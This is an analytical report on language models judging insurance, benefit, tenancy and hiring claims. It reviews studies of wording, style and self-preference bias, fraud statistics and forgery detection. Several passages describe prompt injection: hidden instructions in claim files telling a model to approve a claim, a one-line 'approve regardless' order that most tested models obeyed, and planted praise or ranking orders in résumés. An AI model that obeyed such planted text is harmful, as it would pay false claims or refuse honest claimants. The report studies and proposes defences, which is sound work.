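David C advises limiting what a misled model can do. An insurer could follow this advice by having the model only copy the date, provider and total from an invoice, while ordinary software compares them with the policy and decides whether to pay. A hidden instruction to approve the claim would then have no effect, because the model can't approve claims. Hidden text could still make the model report a false total, so the software would need to check the total against a second source, such as OCR of the page or the provider's own record.

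Breaking a decision into small factual questions helps only if the model answers them well. In the part of Roy and colleagues' study without manipulation, the models marked each qualification as present, absent or unclear. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the missing evidence 87% of the time and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. When asked for only a yes or no, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted a software engineer every time, even with three requirements missing. An insurer that relied on such a model would have trouble noticing a missing receipt, even in a claim without hidden text.

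Limiting a model's ability to refuse claims matters as much as limiting its ability to approve payments, because text hidden in an employer's documents could otherwise lead the model to refuse an honest worker's unemployment claim.

An insurer can limit its response to a flag in the same way. Acre's protocol has the AI tool warn the user about suspect text and, in serious cases, hold back its draft until the user confirms. An insurer could set the hidden text aside, assess the visible page as usual and ask the claimant how the file was made. Someone whose scanning app added the text would wait an extra day or two. If the text turns out to be a deliberate instruction, the insurer still has the file as evidence, and the legal consequences for the claimant are a separate question.

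## Experiments on wording, emotion and writing style

A claimant who hides nothing in her file can still choose whether to report a burst pipe in two flat sentences or in a page about her frightened children, and a chatbot can write either version. Researchers have tested whether such choices matter by keeping the facts the same, changing the writing and comparing language models' decisions. Wording made almost no difference when a fixed rule settled the case, but it mattered more when the task required ranking people or using judgement.

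### Hardship stories in cases with fixed rules

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, wrote nine cases in which stated rules give one correct answer: three university appeals, three loan applications and three hospital triage decisions. In the mortgage case, the lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the model should refuse. One version of the file adds her vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger. Another adds a neutral passage of nearly the same length about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden. If the model approves the loan more often with the first version than with the second, the emotional content has probably influenced it. A third version raises the score to 700 and tests whether the model changes its answer when the facts change.

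The main experiment ran in February 2026 on eight models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-7B and two Llama 3 models. Each model judged each version 20 times. Overall, emotional text changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4).

Chun and Elkins express this as a Cohen's h of 0.003. Cohen's h measures the gap between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, as 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. The same gap gives a larger h near 0% or 100%, so a rise from 1% to 5% gives a larger h than a rise from 50% to 54%. The models approved about 35% of cases. From that rate, an h of 0.003 would raise approvals to 35.1%, an h of 0.3 to about 50%, and an h of 0.8 to about 74%.

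Chun and Elkins took their range for people, 0.3 to 0.8, from earlier studies, and no person judged these nine cases. Many of those studies changed how a choice was described and did not add a hardship story. The closest match is a review of 48 studies in which jurors had to disregard inadmissible evidence, with an h of 0.30 to 0.45. The claim that models are about a hundred times steadier than people is therefore rough, though the gap is wide enough that even a large error would not erase it.

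The result did not depend on telling the models to ignore the stories. Without that instruction, emotional text raised approvals by 1.0 point. In the hardest variant, Chun and Elkins also deleted the rules that excluded hardship stories and placed the applicant's statement among the facts. Approvals rose by 2.4 points (interval −1.1 to +5.8), so a modest effect is possible in that variant.

They also tested whether the models would follow the rules under any pressure. A one-line order to approve regardless raised approvals from 34% to 85%. All eight models except Claude Haiku 4.5 largely obeyed it. But the order was placed before the operator's instructions, where a claimant normally cannot write, so it is weaker evidence about orders in a claimant's file than the planted requests described in the previous section.

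### When the story is the evidence

Chun and Elkins deliberately separated feeling from fact. In their triage cases, a patient's description of distress counts only if a measurement supports it. In benefit claims and loss reports, an unsupported description often does count, because the claimant's own account may be the only record of her pain or loss.

Suppose a benefit depends on whether the claimant can prepare a meal. If she writes that she is desperate and ashamed to ask, she adds emotion but nothing relevant to the rule. If she writes that she can't stand for more than five minutes and has to sit down to chop vegetables, the detail is relevant, however sad it sounds, and omitting it would weaken a true claim. A statement that she couldn't get out of bed last Tuesday is harder to classify. It is true and relevant, but if it happened only once in three months and she doesn't say so, a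 reader will assume it happens often.

A workable test for slant is whether the facts she left out would change the decision. By that test, the sentence about Tuesday slants the account, but the one about vegetables does not. An emotional letter may not be slanted, and a dry list of symptoms may be badly slanted if every item comes from her worst week. Software that removed emotional passages before a decision would probably remove relevant details too, mostly from letters by people who don't know which details the rules require.

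Emotion may have more influence when a rule leaves room for judgement. Chun and Elkins tested three borderline cases. In one, a student had finished 40% of an assignment and the rule asked for "substantial progress". The emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points, though the interval (−1.5 to +17.9) included zero. Two models more than accounted for the rise. Approvals rose by 50 points for Llama-3-8B and 37 points for Grok 4.1 Fast, each on about 20 runs per version. The other two borderline cases showed no clear effect. In five separate immigration cases with firm rules, emotional text raised approvals by 0.8 points, a small effect but unlikely to be due to chance.

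The models were also less reliable when a decision depended on paperwork. When Chun and Elkins changed the decisive fact in the loan and triage cases, the models responded correctly at least 97% of the time. In two university cases about whether documents were adequate, they did so only 44% and 55% of the time. A typical insurance claim is more like those two cases than a decision based on a credit score. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), six models correctly decided whether to pay insurance claims 74% to 80% of the time, and got both the decision and the amount right 48% to 73% of the time. The test did not vary the emotional content, but its results suggest that many real claims lack the clear answers that kept the models steady.

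Even where emotion has an effect, it may not help the person who uses it. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models played jurors in controversial criminal cases, and defendants' emotional statements could count for or against them.

### Real complaints in 36 styles

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested a task much closer to claims handling. He took real complaints by US consumers about financial firms and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, representing different combinations of age, place, education and social class, with instructions to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The main test used 1,000 complaints and 72,000 rewritten versions.

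Complaints in older, college-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better. The largest gap in payment rates was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles, or about five payments per 1,000 complaints. Facts mattered far more. When Priest compared versions that added a documented bank error with versions that blamed the customer, the difference in outcome was 49 to 387 times as large as the biggest style gap. A claimant with limited time would therefore gain more from looking for a missing bank statement than from improving her prose.

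These averages are small, but the differences for individuals are larger. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. GPT-4o-mini awarded money for 8.6% of the versions, but 14.6% of complaints won money in some styles and not in others. The wording could decide the outcome for people in that group, and they would have no way of knowing which wording to choose.

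Some of this was inconsistency, since GPT-4o-mini chose a different remedy 2.8% of the time when it judged identical texts again. For Jev, nearly half of the variation between versions of a complaint came from which of the two models had rewritten it. Effects of the intended style that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for only 1.6%. A claimant's choice of chatbot to polish her letter may therefore affect the result more than asking it to make her sound educated.

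The rewrites did not always preserve the facts. Two other models checked a sample. One flagged 3.3% of the rewrites as containing a change that could affect the remedy, and the other flagged 11.7%. When Priest left out the suspect versions, the decisions still disagreed almost as often, so altered facts probably explain little of the result.

### Formal, fluent and confident writing

Style had a larger effect in a study of loan decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on invented applications, changing one feature at a time while keeping the finances the same. A formal tone raised approvals by 3.3 and 4.4 points in two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and had no detectable effect in the other five models. Signs of good English raised approvals by 2 to 5 points in the same two models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

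These models mostly did not mention tone or language when they explained their decisions. A reviewer who checked only the stated reasons would see an argument about debt and income and have no reason to suspect that the applicant's English had mattered. The lender would have to resubmit the same application in different words to find out.

Confident wording may affect AI scores more than fluent English does. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had six models score scientific papers rewritten in different styles. Confident versions outscored hesitant ones 1.3 to 7 times as often as the reverse. For native-sounding versus non-native English, the ratio was at most 1.3. The preference for confidence was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6. These ratios leave out ties, so they don't show how often the wording changed a score.

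If claims software has the same preference, it disadvantages careful people. Someone who writes "I think I locked the window" is accurately telling the insurer that she is unsure. Dropping "I think" makes the sentence stronger and less honest, although the insurer could hardly prove it false. But reviewing a paper is a different task from assessing a burglary, and nobody appears to have run this test on insurance claims.

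### Praise in résumés

Some claimants compete directly with others, most obviously when applying for a flat. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, studied a similar contest, in which GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked ten applicants for an IT support job. The researchers added one sentence to a résumé: "This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate." They call this prompt injection, but under the definitions used here it is slant, because the sentence is ordinary visible text and gives the model no order. A second version ordered the model to rank the candidate above everyone else.

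When all ten applicants had five years' experience and only one used the praise, DeepSeek moved that applicant up by an average of 4.2 places. The maximum possible average was 4.5, because a randomly chosen applicant starts at an average rank of 5.5. One empty sentence therefore put almost any applicant at or near the top of DeepSeek's ranking. GPT-4o-mini moved the applicant up by only 0.6 places on average, but by 2.4 when the sentence was an order instead of praise.

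The advantage shrank as more applicants used the sentence. If k of the ten include it and all of them rise above the rest, their average gain is (10 − k)/2 places. That is 4.5 places for one person, 2.5 for five and zero for ten. In the experiment, the gains with DeepSeek fell towards zero once about eight of the ten applicants had added the praise. The few who don't use it end up at the bottom of the ranking. This is a simple case of the adaptation described in the section on economic models.

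Real differences between applicants also limited the effect. In a group where half the applicants had ten years' experience and half had five, praise still moved a less experienced applicant up by about three places on average with DeepSeek, but had almost no effect with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers measured quality only by years of experience and used one job description, so the results may not apply to other contests.

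Competition has this effect only where places are limited. If an insurer's model assesses each claim separately, every claimant who finds a persuasive phrase can gain from it, and the insurer pays more in total. A queue for urgent help is in between, since each person who moves up delays someone else but doesn't take away their place.

### Benefit questions after an earlier chat

A language model can also pick up clues about who is writing. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took real conversations between people and chatbots and added a question to the end of each. One set of questions gave all the relevant facts about a person and asked whether they qualified for a particular US government benefit. The correct answer did not depend on gender.

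Both models tested, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified than to tell men. The differences were small. In the study's yes-or-no tasks, the average gender and ethnicity effects were roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, which would move a 50% chance of a "yes" by about 2.5 percentage points at most.

The clues came from the earlier conversation, not from a claim form or letter. Some people may have stated their gender outright, and men and women may have discussed different subjects, so writing style may explain only part of the difference. The new question was worded identically for everyone. The finding is therefore most relevant to a chatbot that advises people before they apply. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, they may never make a claim, and no agency would have a record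 of the mistake. Kearney and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the benefits test on newer ones.

### Ranking homeless households

All these experiments assume that a model gives roughly the same answer each time it receives the same input. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) found in *Street-Level AI* that this assumption could fail badly. They used real answers from homeless people in St. Louis to intake questionnaires between 2021 and 2024. The questionnaires came from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, and covered topics such as health, housing history and where the person slept.

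The researchers had a model compare households two at a time and decide which was more vulnerable, then combined the results into a full ranking. They repeated the process with the same model and data, and measured agreement between the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.25 across the three groups. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, it was 0.48 for single adults but only 0.03 for young people, whose rankings were almost unrelated from one run to the next.

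Neither model's rankings agreed much with the official vulnerability scores, although critics say those scores are biased too. Each run used a random selection of pairs, which may explain a little of the disagreement.

The study did not vary anyone's wording, so it does not show whether a better-written answer would have helped. The rankings were so unstable that any benefit from good writing would be hard to notice, and a truthful, detailed answer would not reliably help either. The researchers had to keep the data on their own computers, so they used two small models, both already old by 2025. In a separate test on ten published pairs of households, larger models, including GPT-4, gave much more consistent answers when asked again. An agency with similar privacy rules might also have to use a small local model instead of a stronger one.

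### Text written by other models

Many claimants now use a chatbot to draft or polish what they send. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether this helps when a model also judges the text. They took 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI tools became common, had several models write their own versions, and had the models choose between the human and AI versions. The larger models chose their own versions much more often than the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

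A claimant may not need to guess which model the other side uses. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of products, films and scientific papers. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The models' extra preference for their own text averaged about 2 points, which could be chance, and an average much above 4 points is unlikely. However, Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own résumés to those by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, though those two models showed no consistent preference between models.

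Studies of other kinds of writing have found similar results. In a blind comparison of short stories, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that model judges strongly favoured machine-written stories, but human judges did not share this preference. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers preferred machine-written scientific papers, and suggested that the papers' more varied vocabulary and more complex words might be part of the reason.

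This could matter a good deal for tenancy applicants. A letting agent's software may rank a personal letter written without a chatbot below one written with a chatbot, even if both contain the same facts. The people most likely to write unaided include those who have no computer, have never used a chatbot or feel that using one would be dishonest. As more applicants use chatbots, each user has less of an advantage because more rivals also use one, and applicants who write unaided fall further behind.

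Insurance and benefit claimants probably have less to lose, because facts and rules usually count for more in their cases, but there is little direct evidence. Priest's style comparisons used only machine-written versions, so they don't show how a person's own letter would fare against a polished one. None of the experiments in this section used the leading models of late 2026, and the study of product descriptions included models as old as GPT-3.5.

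Simple changes can reduce the advantage. Xu and colleagues told the judging model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combined its vote with those of smaller models, and cut the preference for machine-written résumés by 17% to 63%. An insurer could also have a model rewrite every letter in one plain style before another model assesses it. When Priest tried this, the gaps between education levels and social classes shrank by about 90% for GPT-4o-mini. But two of Jev's gaps reversed direction, and individual decisions did not become more consistent.

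Rewriting also creates a new risk for honest claimants. In 6.5% of the standardised letters, at least one of Priest's two checking models found a change that could affect the remedy. A claimant could lose money over a sentence she never wrote, unless the insurer keeps her original and someone compares it with the rewritten version before refusing her claim.

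## What fraud figures and prosecutions show

Experiments can measure how a model reacts to a doctored or polished document, but not how many claimants send one. People mostly use published fraud figures for that, but none of the main totals counts forged documents. Some figures count claims that looked suspicious, some count claims that an insurer refused, and some only count managers' answers to a survey.

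### What UK insurers count

UK insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion in 2025, according to Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*, which reports annual data from the insurers' trade association, the ABI. The number of cases fell by 2.7% from 2024, while their value rose by 14%. The average case was worth £14,300, and motor insurance accounted for 55% of cases.

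The ABI counts fraud as "detected" when an insurer concludes that fraud is more likely than not and an outcome such as a refusal, an admission, a prosecution or a stopped payment follows. VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), a review of fraud statistics in 18 countries by a company that sells technology for verifying digital evidence, gives this definition. It doesn't require a court to find fraud, so the total can include claims that insurers refused by mistake.

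The £1.34 billion also measures how much people claimed rather than how much of it they invented. If someone loses £1,000 in a burglary and claims £1,500, the full £1,500 presumably goes into the total. Exaggerated loss was the most common type of fraud, with 26,900 cases, so the total probably includes a good deal of genuine loss.

Small year-to-year changes in ABI's figures mean little. ABI originally reported 98,400 cases worth £1.16 billion for 2024, a rise of £20 million on 2023. Its 2025 release puts the 2024 value at £1.18 billion, and the percentages in that release imply about 96,500 cases. The revision to the value was as large as the rise originally reported for 2024.

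Travel insurance had the sharpest rise in cases, up 85% to 4,500, but their value rose by only 16%, to £8.6 million, so the average suspect travel claim fell from about £3,000 to £1,900. This could be because AI tools made small exaggerations easier, or because insurers began checking small claims they used to pay without question.

Individual insurers are less careful with their terms. Aviva (2026) reported more than 18,400 "suspect" claims worth £233 million in 2025, and in the same announcement called them detected fraud. *Aviva flags sharp rise in fraudulent insurance claims* (Araullo) reports that for 2024, Aviva declined 12,700 claims for fraud, worth £127 million, and was still investigating a larger number, 14,600. Some of the people under investigation were presumably honest.

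The value of Aviva's total rose 83% between the two years, but the 2025 figure was the first to include Direct Line, an insurer it bought that July. Aviva reports that, excluding Direct Line, fraud in its home insurance rose 15% and the value of detected motor fraud rose 39%.

Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* (2026) reports £86.8 million of detected fraud in motor, home and travel claims in 2025, up 71% from £50.9 million. The company attributes the rise partly to better detection. That could explain all of it. If the amount of fraud had stayed the same and Admiral had gone from catching 35% of it to catching 60%, its total would have risen by 71%. (Both rates are invented, because nobody knows how much fraud Admiral misses.)

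Simms (2026) reports in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* that Zurich detected 4,359 cases over 12 months, averaging about £25,000 each. Aviva's average was about £12,700. Zurich's average may be higher because its total includes casualty claims, which cover injuries and liability and tend to be large, rather than because its customers are more dishonest.

### From a flag to a conviction

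Italy publishes figures for each stage between a first suspicion and a conviction. VentaVid takes these numbers for motor liability claims in 2024 from the Italian insurance regulator's report:

| Stage | Number | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,509,540 | 100% |
| At least one risk indicator | 613,728 | 24% |
| Investigated further | 292,170 | 12% |
| Criminal complaints | 2,938 | 0.12% |
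| Convictions recorded that year | 29 | 0.001% |

The 29 convictions came from cases begun in earlier years, so they do not show how many of the 2024 complaints will succeed. They are also a poor measure of how much fraud there is, because an insurer that refuses a false claim has little reason to pursue the claimant in criminal court. But the regulator's indicators flagged about 209 claims for every one that led to a complaint. A journalist could use the same report to put the Italian fraud rate at either a quarter of claims or a thousandth of a percent.

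VentaVid reports that in 2022 Dutch insurers proved fraud in about one in 1,042 claims and in 34% of the investigations they opened. Some of the people investigated in the other 66% may have cheated without leaving enough evidence to prove it, and others had done nothing wrong.

The Dutch figures also show no sign that generative AI coincided with a surge in detected fraud up to 2024. Insurers prevented €98.8 million of wrongful payments in 2014 and €95.6 million in 2024, a slight fall even before adjusting for inflation. However, the 2024 figure was the highest in five years, and a change in how insurers registered cases affected the 2023 count. The figures include fraud by people taking out a policy, which made up most of the cases in several years. They exclude forgeries that insurers failed to detect.

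### Lone claimants, gangs and professionals

Most detected fraud seems to be relatively simple. The ABI data include 26,900 cases of exaggerated loss and about 5,600 in which someone staged or invented the incident. Staged and invented incidents grew by 30% in a year, the largest rise of any type. Aviva saw the opposite in its motor business, where fraudsters were moving from staged collisions towards inflated repairs, hire charges and injuries. Both trends can be true because the ABI category also covers invented losses at home or on holiday.

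Courts tend to see the more serious cases. Aviva describes one in which fraudsters deliberately caused a collision and claimed £470,000, mostly by inflating injuries and car hire costs. Video showed that none of the witnesses who appeared in court had been at the scene. The case collapsed, and two sisters were later convicted of conspiracy to defraud, one of whom received an immediate prison sentence. In Aviva's account, the decisive lies were told in testimony and involved no forged images or AI.

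In other cases, the insurer decides without a court. Admiral rejected a claim from someone who said they and their mother had been hurt in a minor accident. Dashcam footage showed that nobody had been in the car. The footage is strong evidence, but the case is still the insurer's account of a claim it refused, so it should not be counted with the convictions.

Some fraud is committed by professionals who work on claims, and they don't clearly belong with either individuals or organised groups. Aviva says a small number of loss assessors, whom policyholders hire to handle their claims, are inflating repair costs and the value of contents. In a US case that VentaVid lists, one appraiser used the same photograph in 170 claims over two years, at a cost of more than $1 million. A claimant may not know that their file contains such a photograph, so if software flags the file, the insurer needs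 to find out who supplied the picture before accusing anyone.

### How much of the fraud involves AI

None of these UK totals shows what share involved AI-made material. Aviva reports a "growing number" of motor claims supported by AI-generated images and manipulated documents, but does not give the number. Admiral lists five recent examples of false or altered images and names AI in only one, a picture of a designer watch that a filter had made to look damaged. Two others were made in Photoshop, and one was a photo of damaged luggage taken from the internet. The fifth was the image of the car from section 1 with a changed number plate, an edit that can be made without AI.

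VentaVid searched and found that, as of September 2026, no insurer, regulator or association in its 18 countries had published the share of claim photographs that were AI-generated or digitally manipulated. VentaVid has a commercial interest in the subject, but this finding leaves it without several numbers that would have helped it sell its product.

Two older measurements come closest. In 2023 the data company Verisk examined 768,000 images from US insurance claims and found that 1,967 (0.26%) were duplicates. One photograph appeared in 44 claims. Verisk sells image checks and did not publish how it chose the sample. More importantly, checking for duplicates finds reused pictures but would miss a newly generated image.

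In Sweden, 5% of the claims that insurers refused in 2022 had manipulated attachments, such as receipts or photos with a changed date or place. If insurers refused one claim in fifty, for example, that would be one in a thousand of all claims, not counting any manipulated files they missed.

Allianz UK reported in 2024 that cases involving photo-editing apps had risen by 300% between 2021/22 and 2022/23. Later accounts described this as a 300% rise in deepfakes, although people had used the apps to alter genuine photos, videos and documents. Allianz gave no case numbers, so the rise could have been from 5 to 20 or from 500 to 2,000.

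Some fully generated images have reached insurers. VentaVid's examples include a Norwegian claim for glasses that had three arms in the photo, and a Belgian picture of water damage with an extra window. These examples are a poor guide to the quality of other forgeries, because insurers publish the ones they catch, and clumsy ones are the easiest to catch.

### The claim that a quarter of claims contain altered media

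Anderson (2026) gave a much larger figure in *Combating AI-Generated Media Fraud in Insurance Claims*, published by the insurance software company Guidewire. He wrote that 20–30% of claims "may now include" altered images, fabricated documents or synthetic medical reports, and credited a September 2025 article by Shift Technology, which sells fraud detection software.

The surviving copy of that article, Shift Technology's *2025*, gives a different range for the share, 25–30%. It is also more specific about the cause, referring to material altered with generative AI. It attributes the figure to "recent studies" but names none, and gives no sample, period or country. The author is the company's head of sales enablement. VentaVid could not find the article when it tried to trace the figure.

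The article also misleadingly describes US insurance fraud as having jumped to $308.6 billion a year from about $80 billion "cited just two years ago". According to VentaVid, the $80 billion estimate dates from 1995, and the group that produced it did not update it until 2022. The newer figure is a percentage applied to total losses, and that percentage is based on interviews with claims adjusters in the late 1980s.

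A rate of 25% is hard to reconcile with what insurers find. At that rate, 250 of every 1,000 claims would contain AI-altered material, but Dutch insurers proved fraud of any kind in only about one in 1,000. The two figures come from different countries and years, and some altered material is harmless, such as a photo an honest claimant sharpened. Even so, insurers would have to be missing or ignoring nearly all of the altered material, which is possible but which nobody has shown.

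Public opinion is no better as evidence, because consumers are guessing about other people's claims. In a Verisk survey, 62% of consumers thought that people used AI editing tools to manipulate claim documents often or very often, where "often" meant 21–50% of the time.

The figure matters because an insurer may use it to decide how far to trust a flag. The check described in Section 1 catches about 80% of forgeries and wrongly flags about 4.5% of genuine documents. If a quarter of documents were forged, about 86% of its flags would be correct, and a claims handler could reasonably start from suspicion. If one document in 1,000 were forged, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. A handler who assumed the higher forgery rate when the lower one was true would wrongly treat almost every flagged claimant as a probable forger.

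### What 93% of landlords reported

In a survey that the National Multifamily Housing Council, a trade association for apartment companies, published in January 2024, 70 of 75 owners, developers and managers (93.3%) said they had experienced fraud in the previous 12 months. Of those 70, 84.3% had seen applicants falsify payslips, employment references or other proof of income. Articles about rental fraud often cite the 93.3% figure as the share of US housing operators that have experienced it, and some 2026 pages present it as new.

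The result is a very poor guide to the share of applications that are false, because a company counts as a "yes" after a single case. If a share p of applications is fraudulent and a company receives n applications in a year, the chance that at least one is fraudulent is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one application in ten is fraudulent, this chance reaches 93% after 26 applications. If only one in 1,000 is, it reaches 93% after about 2,700, which a large company with thousands of flats could easily receive. The survey result is therefore consistent with both rates.

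Verisk found that 99% of insurers have encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation. VentaVid gives the sample as 300 claims professionals. The 99% figure also doesn't measure how common such documents are, because someone who handles claims for long enough will probably see one even if they are very rare.

A second tenancy figure, that one application in eight is fraudulent, correctly uses applications as its denominator. But it appears to come from companies that screen applicants' documents. Landlords who already suspect fraud are more likely to buy screening, so their applicants may not be typical. A company that counts flagged files also counts genuine files flagged by mistake. If software caught 80% of forged files but wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones, it would flag one application in eight when only about 3.6% were forged.

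The FBI's figure of $275 million is further from the subject. It is the total losses people reported to the bureau's internet crime centre under "real estate", a category that includes property investments, timeshares and rentals. Many rental victims are would-be tenants who paid a deposit for a flat that did not exist or that the advertiser did not own. The total therefore includes money stolen from applicants and can't be used to estimate how much applicants take from landlords with forged payslips.

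Court cases provide little of the missing information on tenancy fraud, because most of it probably never leads to a verdict. A landlord who notices a false payslip can refuse the application, and one who notices only after the tenant has moved in will usually care more about the unpaid rent than about a prosecution. Many accusations of tenancy fraud are never tested in court either.

### Fraud and error in benefits

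Benefit agencies have a better method. DWP reviews a random sample of claims in detail each year and uses the results to estimate overpayments across the whole system, including those nobody had noticed. For the year to March 2025, it estimated overpayments of about £9.5 billion, or 3.3% of benefit spending. It attributed about £6.5 billion to fraud, £1.9 billion to claimants' mistakes and £1.0 billion to its officials' mistakes.

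Nearly a third of the £9.5 billion overpaid came from honest mistakes, such as a claimant misreading a form or an official entering the wrong rent. A headline that gives the full amount as the cost of benefit fraud therefore overstates the fraud. DWP also estimated that it had underpaid claimants by more than £1 billion in the same year.

Even the £6.5 billion is not proven fraud in the criminal sense. DWP, not a court, classes an overpayment as fraud if the claimant did not meet the conditions for the money, could reasonably be expected to know that this affected the award, and lost some or all of it after the review. Its judgement about what the claimant should have known can be wrong.

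Little of this estimate concerns forged documents. DWP breaks it down by reason, such as undeclared earnings, savings above the limit or a partner living in the home, rather than by how documents were produced. A claimant who does not disclose £20,000 in the bank has submitted no false document for software to examine, and only a record from the bank would reveal the money.

The best-known case that did depend on forged papers predates ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2021, five people in London obtained about £54 million through false claims for Universal Credit. They supported the claims with forged tenancy agreements, payslips, and letters from landlords, employers and doctors. When DWP rejected a claim, they altered it and resubmitted it. Investigators found packs of papers prepared for individual claims. All five pleaded guilty, and in May 2024 a court sentenced them to between three and eight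 years in prison.

The group needed organisation more than technical skill, because DWP accepted documents that each claimant appeared to have supplied and often did not check them with the supposed issuer. Generative AI would make such packs easier to produce and vary, so fewer would share a layout or phrase. It would not by itself supply the bank accounts and identities needed to collect the money.

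The £54 million in this case was spread over about four and a half years. That is roughly £12 million a year, or about 0.2% of the fraud that DWP estimated for the year to March 2025. Organised forgery leads to the memorable prosecutions, but most of the estimated loss comes from a very large number of separate claims. The official estimates do not record the use of AI-made documents, so it is unclear how much they have contributed to benefit fraud since the case.

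### Coaching, templates and lawful advice

People who help others to claim fall between the gang and the lone claimant. Many of them do nothing wrong. A charity worker may explain that a disability form asks how often someone can cook a meal, not whether they have ever managed it, so the claimant gives a fuller and more accurate answer. The help becomes coaching in fraud when the adviser also supplies the facts, for instance in a model answer that lists symptoms the claimant doesn't have.

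The format alone doesn't show which of these is happening. A video about how to answer a benefit form can explain the rules, or it can recite phrases that supposedly win points. A blank list for stolen goods helps a burglary victim remember what she owned. A payslip template with an employer's logo and invented tax figures has few honest uses for someone who doesn't work there, even if a website sells it as a novelty. In each case, it helps to ask whether the claimant could sign the result truthfully.

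Some people who pass on bad advice may believe it is harmless. In Admiral's survey, 27% of respondents did not know what counts as insurance fraud and thought, for example, that exaggerating a claim was legal. One in eight admitted to having inflated a claim. This does not measure the share of claims that are inflated, because someone who exaggerated once counts the same as someone who does it every time. The true share of people who have inflated a claim could be higher, because some respondents will not have wanted to admit it.

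Buyers can also be victims. Aviva identified 7% more policies from "ghost brokers" in 2025. These sellers use social media and messaging apps to offer cheap car insurance, mostly to young drivers, and either invent the policy or obtain it with false details. The driver often learns this only when an insurer refuses a claim. The file may not show whether the broker or the driver gave a false address.

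None of the fraud totals separates coached claims from the rest, so nobody knows whether online templates have increased fraud or mainly changed its wording. Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud. Fifty letters with the same three paragraphs could come from a forger's customers or from honest tenants helped by one advice centre after the same flood. Software that treats the repetition as a sign of organised fraud would flag both groups.

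## Detecting forged documents and checking facts at the source

Nobody knows what share of claim documents is forged, but an insurer or landlord still has to decide whether to accept a particular payslip or photo. They can examine the file for signs of forgery or check the facts with whoever holds the record. In recent tests, both people and software often failed to spot forgeries made with the newest image generators. Asking the record holder is more reliable, but some honest claimants have no record to check.

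### Are people no better than chance?

Sources of very different quality report that people do no better than chance at spotting AI-made evidence. *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, a summary of industry research by the consulting firm Milliman, puts human accuracy on photos of damaged cars at 50%, even for experienced professionals, but does not give the number of people or photos. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports 50.1% accuracy for receipts and forms that researchers had altered with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

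People did better in other tests. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users averaged 54% accuracy, but Pavão had deliberately chosen difficult pictures. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI-made images and 74% of real photos.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photos much like those that claimants submit, including damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six image generators make a version of each. They then asked 136 adults without forensic training to judge ten real and ten AI-made pictures each. The participants were right 64.8% of the time. They spotted 93% of the pictures by Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 49% of those by Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51% of those by Flux-2-Max. The claim is therefore roughly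 true of the strongest generators in that test, but not of image generators in general.

Reviewers with the same accuracy can doubt different numbers of honest people. If half the pictures are fake, someone who accepts every picture and someone who tosses a coin are both right 50% of the time, but the coin-tosser rejects half of the genuine pictures while the other rejects none. Tan and colleagues' participants rejected 36% of the real photos overall and 51% of the real receipts. Their reasons for rejecting real receipts included creases, warped paper and badly aligned text, all of which are normal on a printed receipt. The researchers had told participants that some pictures might be AI-made, which may have made them more suspicious than usual.

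Reviewers who do not expect forgery may miss it. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents change the names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar papers to make 134 forged PDFs for three invented loan applicants. Three experienced loan reviewers each checked one applicant's files without being warned about forgery. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%) included a concern caused by the forgery, and all 14 involved numbers that did not match, such as two different account numbers in one statement. The reviewers also complained of cropped transactions and odd backgrounds, but the genuine statements had these too.

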